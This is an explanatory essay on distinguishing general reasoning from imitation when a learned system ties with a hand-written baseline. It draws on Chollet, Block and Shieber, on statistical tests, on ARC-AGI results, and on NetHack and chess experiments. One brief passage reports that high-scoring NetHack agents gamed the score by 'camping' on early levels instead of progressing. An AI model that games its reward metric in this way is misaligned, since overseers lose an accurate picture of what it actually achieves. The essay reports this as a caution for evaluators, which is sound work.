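# How to tell general reasoning from imitation when an AI system matches a hand-written program

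## What it means to match a scripted baseline

A scripted baseline is a program whose decision procedure people wrote by hand for a particular task. Researchers compare other systems with it. If a system that learned from data scores as well as the script, researchers can't tell from the score alone whether it reasons about the task, because several quite different kinds of system would get the same score.

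In a hypothetical puzzle game, the player crosses a grid, picks up coloured keys and opens doors to reach an exit. A programmer writes a script that stores the rule "a key opens doors of its own colour" and searches for the shortest route under that rule. The script solves 45 of 50 levels. A neural network trained on the game also solves 45. The network may have copied the script, if its training data included recordings of the script playing. It may have memorised the levels, if someone had published them before training. It may have learned a shortcut that the script does not use, such as heading for the corner farthest from the start, where the level designer nearly always put the exit. Or it may work out what the keys and doors allow in each level and plan a route accordingly.

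Imitation is reproducing a given procedure's outputs without being able to handle cases that the procedure does not cover. General reasoning is working out solutions to tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. Both definitions depend on what a system can do in cases the script does not cover, so learning from the script's own games does not by itself make a network an imitator. The definitions also leave many cases in between, such as the network that heads for the far corner, which neither imitates the script nor reasons.

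Testers can examine a system beyond the script's coverage in two main ways. A held-out test uses items, rules or tasks withheld from the system and its developers, such as levels the designer never released. A perturbation test changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, if testers swap the colours of two keys, the correct route changes too. For either test, they need to know what is in the harness, the software that supplies a model with prompts, memory and tools during a test. If the harness contains a hand-written route-finder, part of the network's score comes from a script.

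### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Much current thinking about such tests goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, distinguished skill at a given task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he defined intelligence as that efficiency. His measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the data or practice it gets) and how hard it is to generalise from these to the test. If two systems start with similar priors and get similar practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

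Chollet avoids measuring skill directly because developers can "buy" it with priors or with data. In his example of priors, an engineer solves an IQ test item and writes the solution as code. The code then gets the item right, but the engineer did the thinking, and Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper that carry a proof. His example of data is a table that stores each situation with the right response and answers a new situation with the response for the nearest stored one. With enough examples, such a table can play any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. However, adding data does not extend its reach beyond the stored situations, because that depends on how nearness is measured. In the key-and-door game, the script got its 45 levels through priors, and a memorising network would get them through data.

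The formal part of Chollet's framework distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it generates, which is a frozen procedure for one task. A scripted baseline is a skill program, and the intelligent system that generated it is the programmer. So when the network ties with the script on 50 levels, one frozen procedure has tied with another. The tie gives no information about how well the network, or the training process behind it, would produce a procedure for a different game.

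Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, and we can fairly infer that ability from their play. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a machine that became competent in some other way. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it played a restricted version of the game with only 16 of more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably.

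Chollet also grades generalisation by how far the new situation lies from the old ones:

- A program that plays noughts and crosses by enumerating every position does not generalise at all, since nothing it meets is uncertain.
- Local generalisation, or robustness, is the handling of new cases from a known distribution. Fresh levels from the designer's usual level generator would test for this.
- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a wide category of tasks without further human help, including situations that the creators could not have foreseen. One of his examples is a household robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.
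- Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he knew of no example outside biology.

The programmer's script may solve a level it has never run on because the programmer foresaw coloured keys and matching doors and wrote a rule for them. This counts as success on a new case under what Chollet calls system-centric generalisation, which considers only what the system itself has encountered. Developer-aware generalisation treats the developer as part of the system, so a situation is new only if neither the system nor the developer has encountered it before. Without this condition, any competent script would pass as a good generaliser.

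The same condition applies to learned systems, where it now matters more. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without leaking any test items. They have the model invent and solve tasks of the same type, check the solutions automatically, train it on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeat. The loop can run to millions of tasks. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes this has happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier sets of grid puzzles. If so, each test puzzle was new to the models, but their training had covered most puzzles like it.

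Chollet does not present his definition of intelligence as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his framework, accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. His 2019 judgement that deep-learning systems were capable only of local generalisation also now looks dated, because the ARC Prize Foundation credits reasoning models with some real ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Neither point does much to weaken the principle that matters for a scripted baseline, which is that a score means little until one knows what knowledge and experience the system and its developers brought to the test.

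### The lookup table

Chollet's remedy is to choose better tasks, but an older argument in philosophy holds that no choice of tasks could be enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. His target was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

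Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which everything one party says is sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the stored list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After each further reply, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far, until the hour ends. The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge might say, but in Block's words it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. Block also describes a person, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by relaying each one's moves to the other.

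The obvious objection to Block's lookup table is its size. He uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for a conversation of 100 sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute. His argument excludes only processing as poor as table lookup, so Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent. Likewise, a network does not have to solve the key-and-door game as a person would, or as the script does, to count as reasoning.

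The objection that stored answers would take up too much space doesn't rule out memorization on benchmarks. The solutions to 50 published levels fit in a few kilobytes, and a program that only replays recorded moves scores 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3.

One reply to Block is that the table does not matter so long as the behaviour is broad enough. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines an agent's intelligence as its performance across all computable environments, with more weight on those that a short program can describe. Legg and Hutter write of a machine that succeeded everywhere using a gigantic table: "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". Their definition leaves out computing resources, though it does reward an agent for learning quickly from data. A table for 50 puzzle levels would score almost nothing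 on this measure, and a table that scored highly would be as useful for their purposes as a clever algorithm.

Others emphasize efficiency. Block credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with the proposal that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson reports the reasoning behind it from an earlier debate, without taking a side on the metaphysics. According to this argument, if a compact, efficient program passed the test, anyone explaining how would have to suppose that it contained abstract concepts and some capacity to learn and reason. Block replies that a limit on how the machine does its processing is a condition on its internal workings, so the proposal concedes his main point. He also objects that the limit is hard to set. If postponing the explosion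 until the test is over is enough, some variant of his table may qualify as intelligent, but if intelligence requires avoiding the explosion entirely, human beings may not qualify.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, found a way to get evidence about how a machine works internally from its behaviour alone. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) accepts Block's point that a lookup table could in principle pass the test, and asks how much we must assume about the physical world to rule the table out. A shorter version, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), gives the calculation. Suppose that a machine has the general capacity if it could respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. Judges draw 1,000 sequences at random and pass the machine if it handles more than three quarters of them. A machine without the capacity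 then passes with a probability of about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that has the capacity through memorisation needs storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber puts the information capacity of the universe at 10¹²⁰ bits, rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe, and finds that memorising conversations of about 140 words, less than a minute of speech, would take more storage than that.

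This is a strong result, but it depends on random draws from a space far too large to store, and a fixed set of public levels is neither random nor large. It also rules out only memorisation, and a network can imitate a script without memorising levels. The key-and-door script might solve an unlimited number of levels in a few hundred lines, so a network that had absorbed it would easily pass Shieber's test on ordinary levels while still being an imitator.

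The evidence a tester should collect depends on which of these arguments she accepts. If Legg and Hutter are right, she needs more environments, and more varied ones, but doesn't need to look inside the network. If Block is right, even a perfect record across all of them isn't enough, and she also needs evidence of what information the network uses and what it does with it. Chollet's framework adds a record of the priors and training data behind each score. The disagreement matters less in practice, because real lookup tables and scripts cover only a limited set of situations, and a tester can easily go beyond that set by introducing a rule that nobody anticipated.

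### How far a result should move an opinion

A small calculation shows why a match is weak evidence and a changed rule can be strong. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | reasoning) / P(result | imitation)

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that before any test an observer assigns a probability of 0.20 to reasoning and 0.80 to imitation. Suppose also that the network would match the script's score with probability 0.9 whether it reasons or imitates the script. Because a match is equally likely under both hypotheses, the observer who learns of one should still assign 0.20 to reasoning. Running more levels of the same kind does not help, as long as both hypotheses predict the same outcome on them.

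Now the testers change a rule so that red keys open blue doors, and a few example moves show the change. A reasoner passes with probability 0.8, since reasoners make mistakes, and an imitator passes with probability 0.1, since the old route occasionally still works. A pass multiplies the odds of reasoning by 8, from 0.25 to 2, which raises the probability from 0.20 to about 0.67. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, which lowers the probability to about 0.05.

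The strength of the test depends mostly on the 0.1, which testers can estimate instead of guessing by running the script on the changed levels and counting its successes. If the old route worked on 40% of them, the ratio would fall from 8 to 2, and a pass would raise the observer's probability of general reasoning to only 0.33.

The calculation also assumes that reasoning and imitation are the only possible explanations. Suppose the far-corner shortcut has a prior of 0.20, which leaves 0.60 for imitation, and still works half the time after the rule change, because it depends on where the exit is and hardly at all on the colour of the keys. A pass then puts the probability of reasoning at 0.50 and raises that of the shortcut from 0.20 to 0.31. The testers would have to move the exits to distinguish between these two.

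## Stating the claim and checking that the match is real

"The network matches the script" can mean at least four things. Testers need to decide which they mean before running any tests, because a result that supports one claim may be irrelevant to another. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest, using the key-and-door game as an example.

| Claim | What the network does | What would refute it |
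|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | Solves as many of the designer's levels as the script does | A gap wider than an agreed margin, on enough levels to exclude chance |
| Reliable execution | Still solves levels with larger grids, more keys or reworded instructions | Its success rate falls on these levels while the script's holds steady |
| Success under changed rules | Finds the route when red keys open blue doors | It has seen the new rule but keeps to the old routes, or does no better than the unmodified script |
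| Efficient learning | Picks up an unfamiliar game with about as much practice as a person needs | It needs far more practice, or succeeds only after its developers build practice games or tools for it |

A system can satisfy a stronger claim and fail a weaker one. For example, a person who has just learned the game may score lower than the script on the designer's 50 levels through carelessness, but still adapt to the new key rule after one move. So general reasoning does not require equal scores. Reliable execution also does not help to tell reasoning from imitation, because a perfect copy of the script would be just as reliable.

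A claim also has to state how many attempts the system gets, what its harness contains and how much computing it may use. Results on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's 2019 set of grid puzzles, show why. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at an estimated $200 a puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000 a puzzle. A version that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. The claim that "o3" matches a script that scores 75% is therefore true of the preview but not of the released version at that setting.

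### Choosing the comparisons

A match with the script is worth investigating only if cruder methods fail to match it too.

The crudest comparison is with random play. If a program that presses buttons at random solves a sizable share of the levels, the levels are too easy to support any of the four claims. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, ARC-AGI-3 includes only levels that a random player would solve at most once in 10,000 tries.

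An input-blind policy ignores the input under test but may use everything else. In the key-and-door game, such a policy could read the walls and the exit but not the colours of the keys. It can do much better than random play when some answers are more common than others. Suppose the red key is the right one in 60% of levels, and the blue and green keys in 20% each. A program that picks a key at random is right a third of the time, while one that always picks red is right 60% of the time. A network that picks the right key in 60% of levels is therefore well above chance, but it may not use the colours at all.

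Nearest-neighbour recall is a test for memory. The tester builds a table like Chollet's from the training levels and, for each test level, replays the solution to the most similar training level. If this scores about as well as the network, the network's score is not evidence of anything beyond recall. It makes sense to try several measures of similarity and keep the best score. If a model's training data are secret, the tester can search only the public material, so the score is a lower limit on what recall could achieve.

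The tester should run the script on every version of the test, including those with changed rules, and should also run it with more search. If the network beats a script that looks 10 moves ahead, the tester can let the script look 20 moves ahead, or give it an hour instead of a minute. If the script then catches up, computing power is enough to explain the network's lead.

Testing untrained people shows whether the tasks can be done without preparation. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people on candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. They paid participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Neither programming skill nor mathematical background was clearly related to performance, which suggests that the puzzles do not depend on specialist training.

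The human score depends on how it is counted. The researchers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so the human panel's score is 100%. But people solved only 66% of the test grids they attempted. A system that scores 80% therefore does better than the typical attempt but worse than the panel as a whole. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, tentatively suggests that the 66% rate may be low partly because some puzzles have two or three equally valid answers. Even an ideal solver would average 50% or less on those puzzles. Testers can check for this by looking at the wrong answers. If many people independently gave the same "wrong" grid, the puzzle is probably ambiguous.

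### What a policy can score without looking

Testers can often calculate the best possible score for an input-blind policy without running anything. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) derives this score for tests with numerical answers. In the paper's experiment, a model watches a video of a droplet falling past a printed ruler and reports how many millimetres each tick stands for. The researchers relabel the ruler so that each tick stands for its true length, half that length or twice that length, and they use the three labellings equally often. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10% of what the ruler shows.

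In general, let a test have several conditions, where condition *j* makes up a share *pⱼ* of the items and has the correct answer *cⱼ*. An answer *v* is correct if it differs from *cⱼ* by no more than *τcⱼ*, where *τ* is the tolerance. The derivation needs two assumptions:

- The correct answers are well separated, meaning that any two of them differ by more than 2*τ* times the larger one.
- The testers assign conditions independently of everything else the policy can see.

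Suppose a blind policy answers *v*, and that *v* is correct in both condition *i* and condition *j*. It then lies within *τcᵢ* of one correct answer and within *τcⱼ* of the other, so the distance between the two correct answers is at most

*τcᵢ* + *τcⱼ* ≤ 2*τ* × max(*cᵢ*, *cⱼ*)

This contradicts the first assumption, so *v* can be correct in at most one condition. By the second assumption, the policy's answer is independent of the condition it faces, so the probability that *v* is correct is that condition's share. A policy that picks its answers at random averages over these probabilities, so its accuracy cannot exceed the largest share. The bound is therefore max *pⱼ*, and a policy reaches it by always giving the correct answer for the most common condition.

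With three equal conditions, the bound is 1/3. If the testers leave out the unrelabelled ruler and score only the other two conditions, the bound rises to 1/2, so a score on those two should be compared with 1/2.

Both assumptions matter. If the two correct answers are 10 and 11 and the tolerance is 10%, an answer of 10.5 is right in both conditions and earns both shares. If the designer of the key-and-door game used blue keys only on large grids, a policy that ignored colour could choose the right key based on grid size.

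A score reliably above the bound rules out every policy that ignores the input, but establishing this takes a fair amount of data. Khanbayov and colleagues calculate that a test with 243 answers has an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over 1/3 only if the model's true success rate is at least 41%. That minimum rises to between 47% and 51% under plausible assumptions about how similar answers to the same clip are.

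A score below the bound is much less conclusive. The three models in the experiment got 0 of 243, 1 of 240 and 0 of 243 right, mostly because they kept reporting round values of 0.5 or 1 millimetre when the true value was 1.5875. When the researchers told the same models to ignore the video and always report the true value, each did better, scoring exactly 27 of 81, or 1/3. To find out whether a system uses an input, testers also have to see how its answers change when the input changes. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that testing a system with several inputs requires at least as many independent changes as there are inputs.

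### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Suppose the script solves 18 of 20 levels and the network solves 14. A standard significance test finds no significant difference at the 5% level, but that doesn't show that the network matches the script. The 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 40 points, and the test used too few levels to find a difference. If a nonsignificant result counted as a match, a tester could make a match more likely by testing fewer levels.

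In a significance test, the tester assumes that the two systems are equally good and checks whether the results would be surprising if that were true. In an equivalence test, she first chooses a margin, the largest difference she would consider unimportant, and assumes that the systems differ by at least that much. She then uses one test to try to rule out that the network is worse by the margin or more, and another to try to rule out that it is better by the margin or more. If each test uses a 5% level, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

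For two systems with success rates *p₁* and *p₂* on *n* separate items each, the usual approximation extends this interval on either side of the observed difference by

1.645 × √[(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)) / *n*]

If both systems score 94% on 100 items each, this gives 1.645 × √(2 × 0.94 × 0.06 / 100), or about 5.5 percentage points, so even identical scores do not establish a match to within ±5 points. Setting the half-width to 5 points and solving for *n* gives about 123 items each, which is enough only if the observed difference is zero. For an 80% chance of passing when the systems are equally good, the tester needs about 387 items each. For the network and script that both solved 45 of 50 levels, the interval is wider, at about ±10 points.

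Running both systems on the same items can help, because the uncertainty then comes only from items that one system solves and the other does not. If each fails 6 of the same 100 items and they share 3 failures, the interval shrinks to about ±4 points. If they share none, it is about ±5.7. These figures are rough because the approximation works poorly with so few failures, so a tester with results like these should use an exact method.

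The margin should also be smaller than the gap between the script and the best of the cruder methods. If nearest-neighbour recall scores 90% on levels where the script scores 94%, then with enough levels, recall would count as matching the script under a margin of ±5 points. The tester should set the margin and the thresholds for accepting each claim before seeing any scores.

Few benchmarks do any of this. Khanbayov and colleagues cite a review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, who found that statistical testing was rare among 445 language-model benchmarks.

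### How far hand-built search can go

The first ARC competition, held in 2020 on the data-science site Kaggle, suggests that a hand-written program need not be a weak opponent on puzzles where every item has a new rule. The winner, who used the name Icecuber, solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without any machine learning.

According to *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), the program applied simple functions to pieces of the input grids, then applied more functions to the results, building a graph of transformations until one of them produced the output grids in the examples. It then applied the same steps to the test grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports that the runner-up used a similar idea, with 50 hand-made grid operations and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising sequences of operations. Icecuber doubted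 that the winning program brought artificial general intelligence any closer.

The program still remained competitive for years. As of May 2025, Chollet and colleagues list it at 17.0% on a different hidden set of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 with a small reasoning budget. If we treat the two results as independent, the 90% interval for Claude's lead runs from about −5 to +13 points. These results do not establish either that Claude was better or that the two were equivalent to within 10 points.

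The same competition shows why the script should also be run with more search. No single entry solved much more than 20% of the hidden puzzles, but all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly with variations on brute-force search. The combined figure overstates how well the method works, since it includes every lucky hit among hundreds of teams. Even so, a learned system that scored 40% would have far outscored the best script without necessarily solving any puzzle that hand-built search could not.

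Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute-force search, partly by combining several rules in one puzzle. Icecuber's program, which uses this kind of search, scored 1.6% on it, and they regard scores below 5% as mostly noise. The low score is therefore better evidence of the limits of brute-force search than of the limits of hand-built programs in general.

A better-designed symbolic program has since done much more. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, which has no neural network and scores 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles. AlexNot looks for short programs that reproduce the example grids with few errors. It varies the candidates through an evolutionary search, guided by pattern-matchers for basic notions such as movement and counting. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds of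 processor time and costs $0.000035, so the competition's 240 hidden puzzles would cost less than one cent.

Case and Danger call AlexNot's score of 13.33% comparable to the top three entries of the 2025 competition, which is generous. Third place scored 12.64%, but first place scored 24.03%, and those entries were scored on hidden puzzles, while AlexNot was scored on puzzles that anyone can inspect. AlexNot combined with the 2025 winner's neural system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

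Symbolic search alone is now far behind the top systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the public leaderboard for a system built on a language model, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the winning score on the private puzzles as 91.25%. But a smaller model that scored 13% on ARC-AGI-2 would still have done no better than a program that has no learned component and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

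### Whether AlexNot counts as a script

AlexNot generates its own program for each puzzle. In Chollet's terms, each of these is a new skill program, whereas the key-and-door script is a single skill program. Case and Danger go further and argue that symbolic reasoning alone can show "non-trivial fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently. They also report that a variant, AlexNot-ODE, rediscovers known differential equations from sparse and noisy data. This is some evidence that the method is not specific to coloured grids, but how strong that evidence is depends on how much they had to rewrite for the new domain.

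However, people wrote the search procedure, the pattern-matchers and the rule for scoring candidates with ARC in mind. Chollet's developer-aware standard counts their foresight as part of the system. AlexNot's search cannot find a puzzle's rule if its building blocks cannot express that rule.

Frieder's agents and AlexNot both construct and test programs for each puzzle, so program search does not decide the question. In Frieder's system, a language model writes the candidate programs using what it learned in training, while AlexNot assembles them from parts that people chose.

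It seems right to treat AlexNot as a scripted baseline, since people wrote its whole decision procedure for this kind of task. But the script performs a search, so it can succeed under some changed rules that nobody wrote down in advance. This makes it a more demanding baseline than the key-and-door script. A network's success under a changed rule is weak evidence of general reasoning if AlexNot can find the same rule by recombining its parts.

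If the network ties with AlexNot, testers could ask people who have seen neither system to write new puzzles. They could then run AlexNot on these puzzles with 100 times its normal search budget and give the network the ones AlexNot still cannot solve.

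## Comparing a learned system with the script it was trained on

AlexNot and a neural network can tie without either having learned from the other, but often the script supplied the network's training data. If the key-and-door network learned only from recordings of the script and then solves as many levels as the script does, copying is the default explanation, because its training rewarded nothing else. To overturn that explanation, a tester has to find behavior that a copy would not produce, and then rule out more mundane reasons for it.

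### How behaviour cloning works

The simplest way to train a network on a script's output is behaviour cloning:

1. Researchers run the script for many games. At each step, they record the history (what the script has seen and done so far) and the action it takes next.
2. They feed a recorded history to the network, which outputs a probability for each possible action.
3. They calculate a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the script's actual action. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.
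4. They adjust the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeat with other histories.
5. They let the network play by itself, choosing each action according to its own probabilities.

In the notation of Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, the training minimises

*L*(*θ*) = −E[log *π*_*θ*(*a* | *h*)]

Here *h* is a history, *a* is the script's action, *π*_*θ*(*a* | *h*) is the probability that a network with weights *θ* gives to that action, and E is the average over the recordings.

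This formula doesn't include the game's score. The script's blunders count as right answers, and the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the script's.

A low loss on recorded games does not guarantee a good copy, because in step 5 the network's own actions determine what it sees next. In a game of 28,000 steps, about the median for the NetHack bot described below, a clone that agrees with the script on 99% of steps would still depart from it about 280 times. Any departure can lead to a situation that the recordings do not cover. Tuyls and colleagues also point to earlier work in which clones that relied on spurious cues predicted the teacher's moves accurately on held-out games but played far worse than the teacher.

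### Whether the two fail on the same items

A system that copies a script well should fail on the same items as the script. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure of this overlap called error consistency. The paper used it to compare people with image-recognition networks, but it works for any two systems that attempt the same items.

Suppose the systems have accuracies *p₁* and *p₂*. If their errors were independent, the expected share of items that both get right or both get wrong would be

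*c*_exp = *p₁p₂* + (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)

The tester counts the share on which they actually agree in this sense, *c*_obs, and calculates Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

A kappa of 1 means that the learned system and the script always succeed and fail in the same cases, and a kappa of 0 means that their results match only as often as chance predicts.

If the script and the network each solve 900 of 1,000 levels, they would both succeed or both fail on 82% of levels by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

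If the learned system and the script agree on 98% of the levels, kappa is 0.16/0.18, or about 0.89. They disagree on 20 levels, and because they fail equally often, each fails 10 that the other solves. They therefore share 90 of their 100 failures.

If the learned system and the script agree on 83% of levels, kappa is only 0.01/0.18, or about 0.06, even though 83% sounds high. They disagree on 170 levels, so each fails 85 that the other solves, and they share 15 errors. Two unrelated systems would share 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 15 is weak evidence of any connection.

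A high kappa does not prove copying. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort in different ways but always produce the same output. Two systems may also share errors because some items are hard for any system. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, image networks of various designs agreed with one another more consistently than people did, although nobody had trained one network to copy another. The tester therefore needs a control, such as a network of similar accuracy that learned from human games and never saw the script's games. If the control shares as many errors with the script as the clone does, the shared errors are not evidence of copying.

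Kappa also doesn't account for which wrong answer each system gave. If the script and the network both fail a level by walking into the same one of ten dead ends, that is better evidence of copying than if they fail in unrelated ways. But a network that copies the script can still have a low kappa if it makes random errors of its own.

### Networks trained on a NetHack bot

Experiments with NetHack, a dungeon-crawling game from 1987, show how hard it can be to copy a complicated script. Each game has a newly generated dungeon of more than 50 levels, and death is permanent. To win, or "ascend", a player has to fetch an amulet from the depths and bring it back to the surface.

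AutoAscend, a hand-written bot, won a 2021 competition that also included learned agents. Its controller switches between eleven strategies for tasks such as fighting, exploring and finding safe food. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), it generally stays on the first dungeon level until its character reaches experience level 8, then descends quickly.

In *Dungeons and Data*, Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) recorded 109,545 AutoAscend games, containing more than 3 billion steps, and trained networks on them. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) recorded about as many games and labelled each step with the strategy AutoAscend was using. Tuyls and colleagues extended the first dataset to about 55 billion steps and trained networks with up to 200 million weights. The first two teams also combined cloning with reinforcement learning (training by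 trial and error), using the game's score as the reward. The table gives mean scores.

| Experiment | Character | Best clone | Best with reinforcement learning | AutoAscend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hambro and colleagues | Any role | 554 | 1,282 | 10,105 |
| Piterbarg and colleagues | Any role | 1,318 | 1,551 | 8,556 |
| Tuyls and colleagues | Human monk | 7,784 | – | 17,274 |

The best clones reached about 5%, 15% and 45% of their teacher's score. The 45% figure is not directly comparable with the others because the monk is one of the easier roles.

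The two later teams reached different conclusions about scale. Piterbarg and colleagues found that scores levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of training games approached 100,000, and that a network with twice as many weights did worse. They concluded that more demonstrations would not be enough to match AutoAscend. The strategy labels raised a simpler network's score from 658 to 931 but lowered the score of their best clone. Tuyls and colleagues then did much better than the earlier clones, mainly by scaling up, although their projected scores also level off well below AutoAscend's.

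Part of the remaining gap may come from the information the networks were given. AutoAscend tracks events over long stretches of the game and relies heavily on its inventory. Tuyls and colleagues found that their networks predicted its actions better when given up to 4,096 steps of history, and better still when given the inventory, which earlier teams had commonly left out. A tester should therefore check that the learner had the same information as the script before taking a difference in behaviour as evidence of a difference in method.

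None of these low scores suggests that the networks learned their own way to play. A system that only imitates a script, without reasoning generally, can still perform worse than the script.

Comparing the two systems where AutoAscend is weak would be more informative. *Katakomba* (2023), which repackages the recordings by character, gives AutoAscend's median score as 11,964 with a human barbarian and 2,043 with a human healer. A clone should show a similar drop, so a learner that played both roles equally well would be doing something the script does not. The drop alone would be poor evidence of copying, though, because healers start out weak and most players find them harder.

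The score also doesn't show how an agent plays. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 competition had learned to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters there instead of making progress towards winning. Testers can catch some of this by also recording depth. In Piterbarg and colleagues' experiments, AutoAscend reached dungeon level 3.1 on average and the best clone reached 1.4.

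### NetHack agents in 2026

The strongest agents no longer learn NetHack by cloning AutoAscend. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this is the first recorded win by an agent built on a language model. Astra wrote its own harness, including helper programs for tedious tasks. Kenny, who had expected a win to require a carefully handcrafted harness, wrote none of it.

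Astra cannot have won by copying AutoAscend, because AutoAscend's recorded games never get close to the amulet. But it could have learned from other sources. Hambro and colleagues published 22,000 winning human games, players maintain a detailed wiki, and Kenny describes the run as open-book, with the game's source code included. The win therefore doesn't show how much Astra worked out for itself.

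Most current research measures something less demanding than winning. BALROG, a benchmark of games for language models, scores an agent by the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level it reaches. The score is the share of human games that went on to win from that point. In an early set of results on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, the best model averaged 1.57%. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the best episode on the leaderboard, by Astra, scored 20.61%. They gave another model, GPT-5.6, a complete log of its own play that it could search with code, and its best first game scored 25.66%.

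When the log carried over between games, the best result in a run of five was 40.8%. On average, the best of five games reached 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, so the model was learning something from earlier games. Some of what it learned may have been specific to one dungeon, because all five games used the same random seed. Using a new seed for the last game would help separate knowledge of NetHack from memory of that dungeon's map.

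Hand-written code in the harness can also account for part of a score. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 skills that language models could call, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. Across 14 models, the skills raised average progression from 0.69% to 1.98%. With them, GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games, compared with 3% when it had to choose each keystroke.

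### A chess network without search

In chess, the learner and teacher match much more closely. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches. People wrote the search, but a small neural network does the scoring, so Stockfish is only partly a scripted baseline.

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human chess games, which gave 15 billion training examples. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million weights to predict these estimates from the board alone. To play, the transformer scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without looking ahead.

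This network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. There are far too many chess positions to memorise, so a lookup table cannot explain the result. But the result shows only what Chollet calls local generalisation, which a good copy of Stockfish would also show.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that people and programs form separate pools of players, so their ratings are hard to compare. Another is that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do. Stockfish's search would normally catch such mistakes.

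The network also receives only the current board as input, so it cannot detect whether a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. In overwhelmingly winning positions, it sometimes made aimless moves instead of finishing the game. To limit this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network rated all five above a 99% chance of winning. A small part of the agent's play therefore came directly from Stockfish, the program it was trained on. Replaying the games without this rule would show how much it affected the results.

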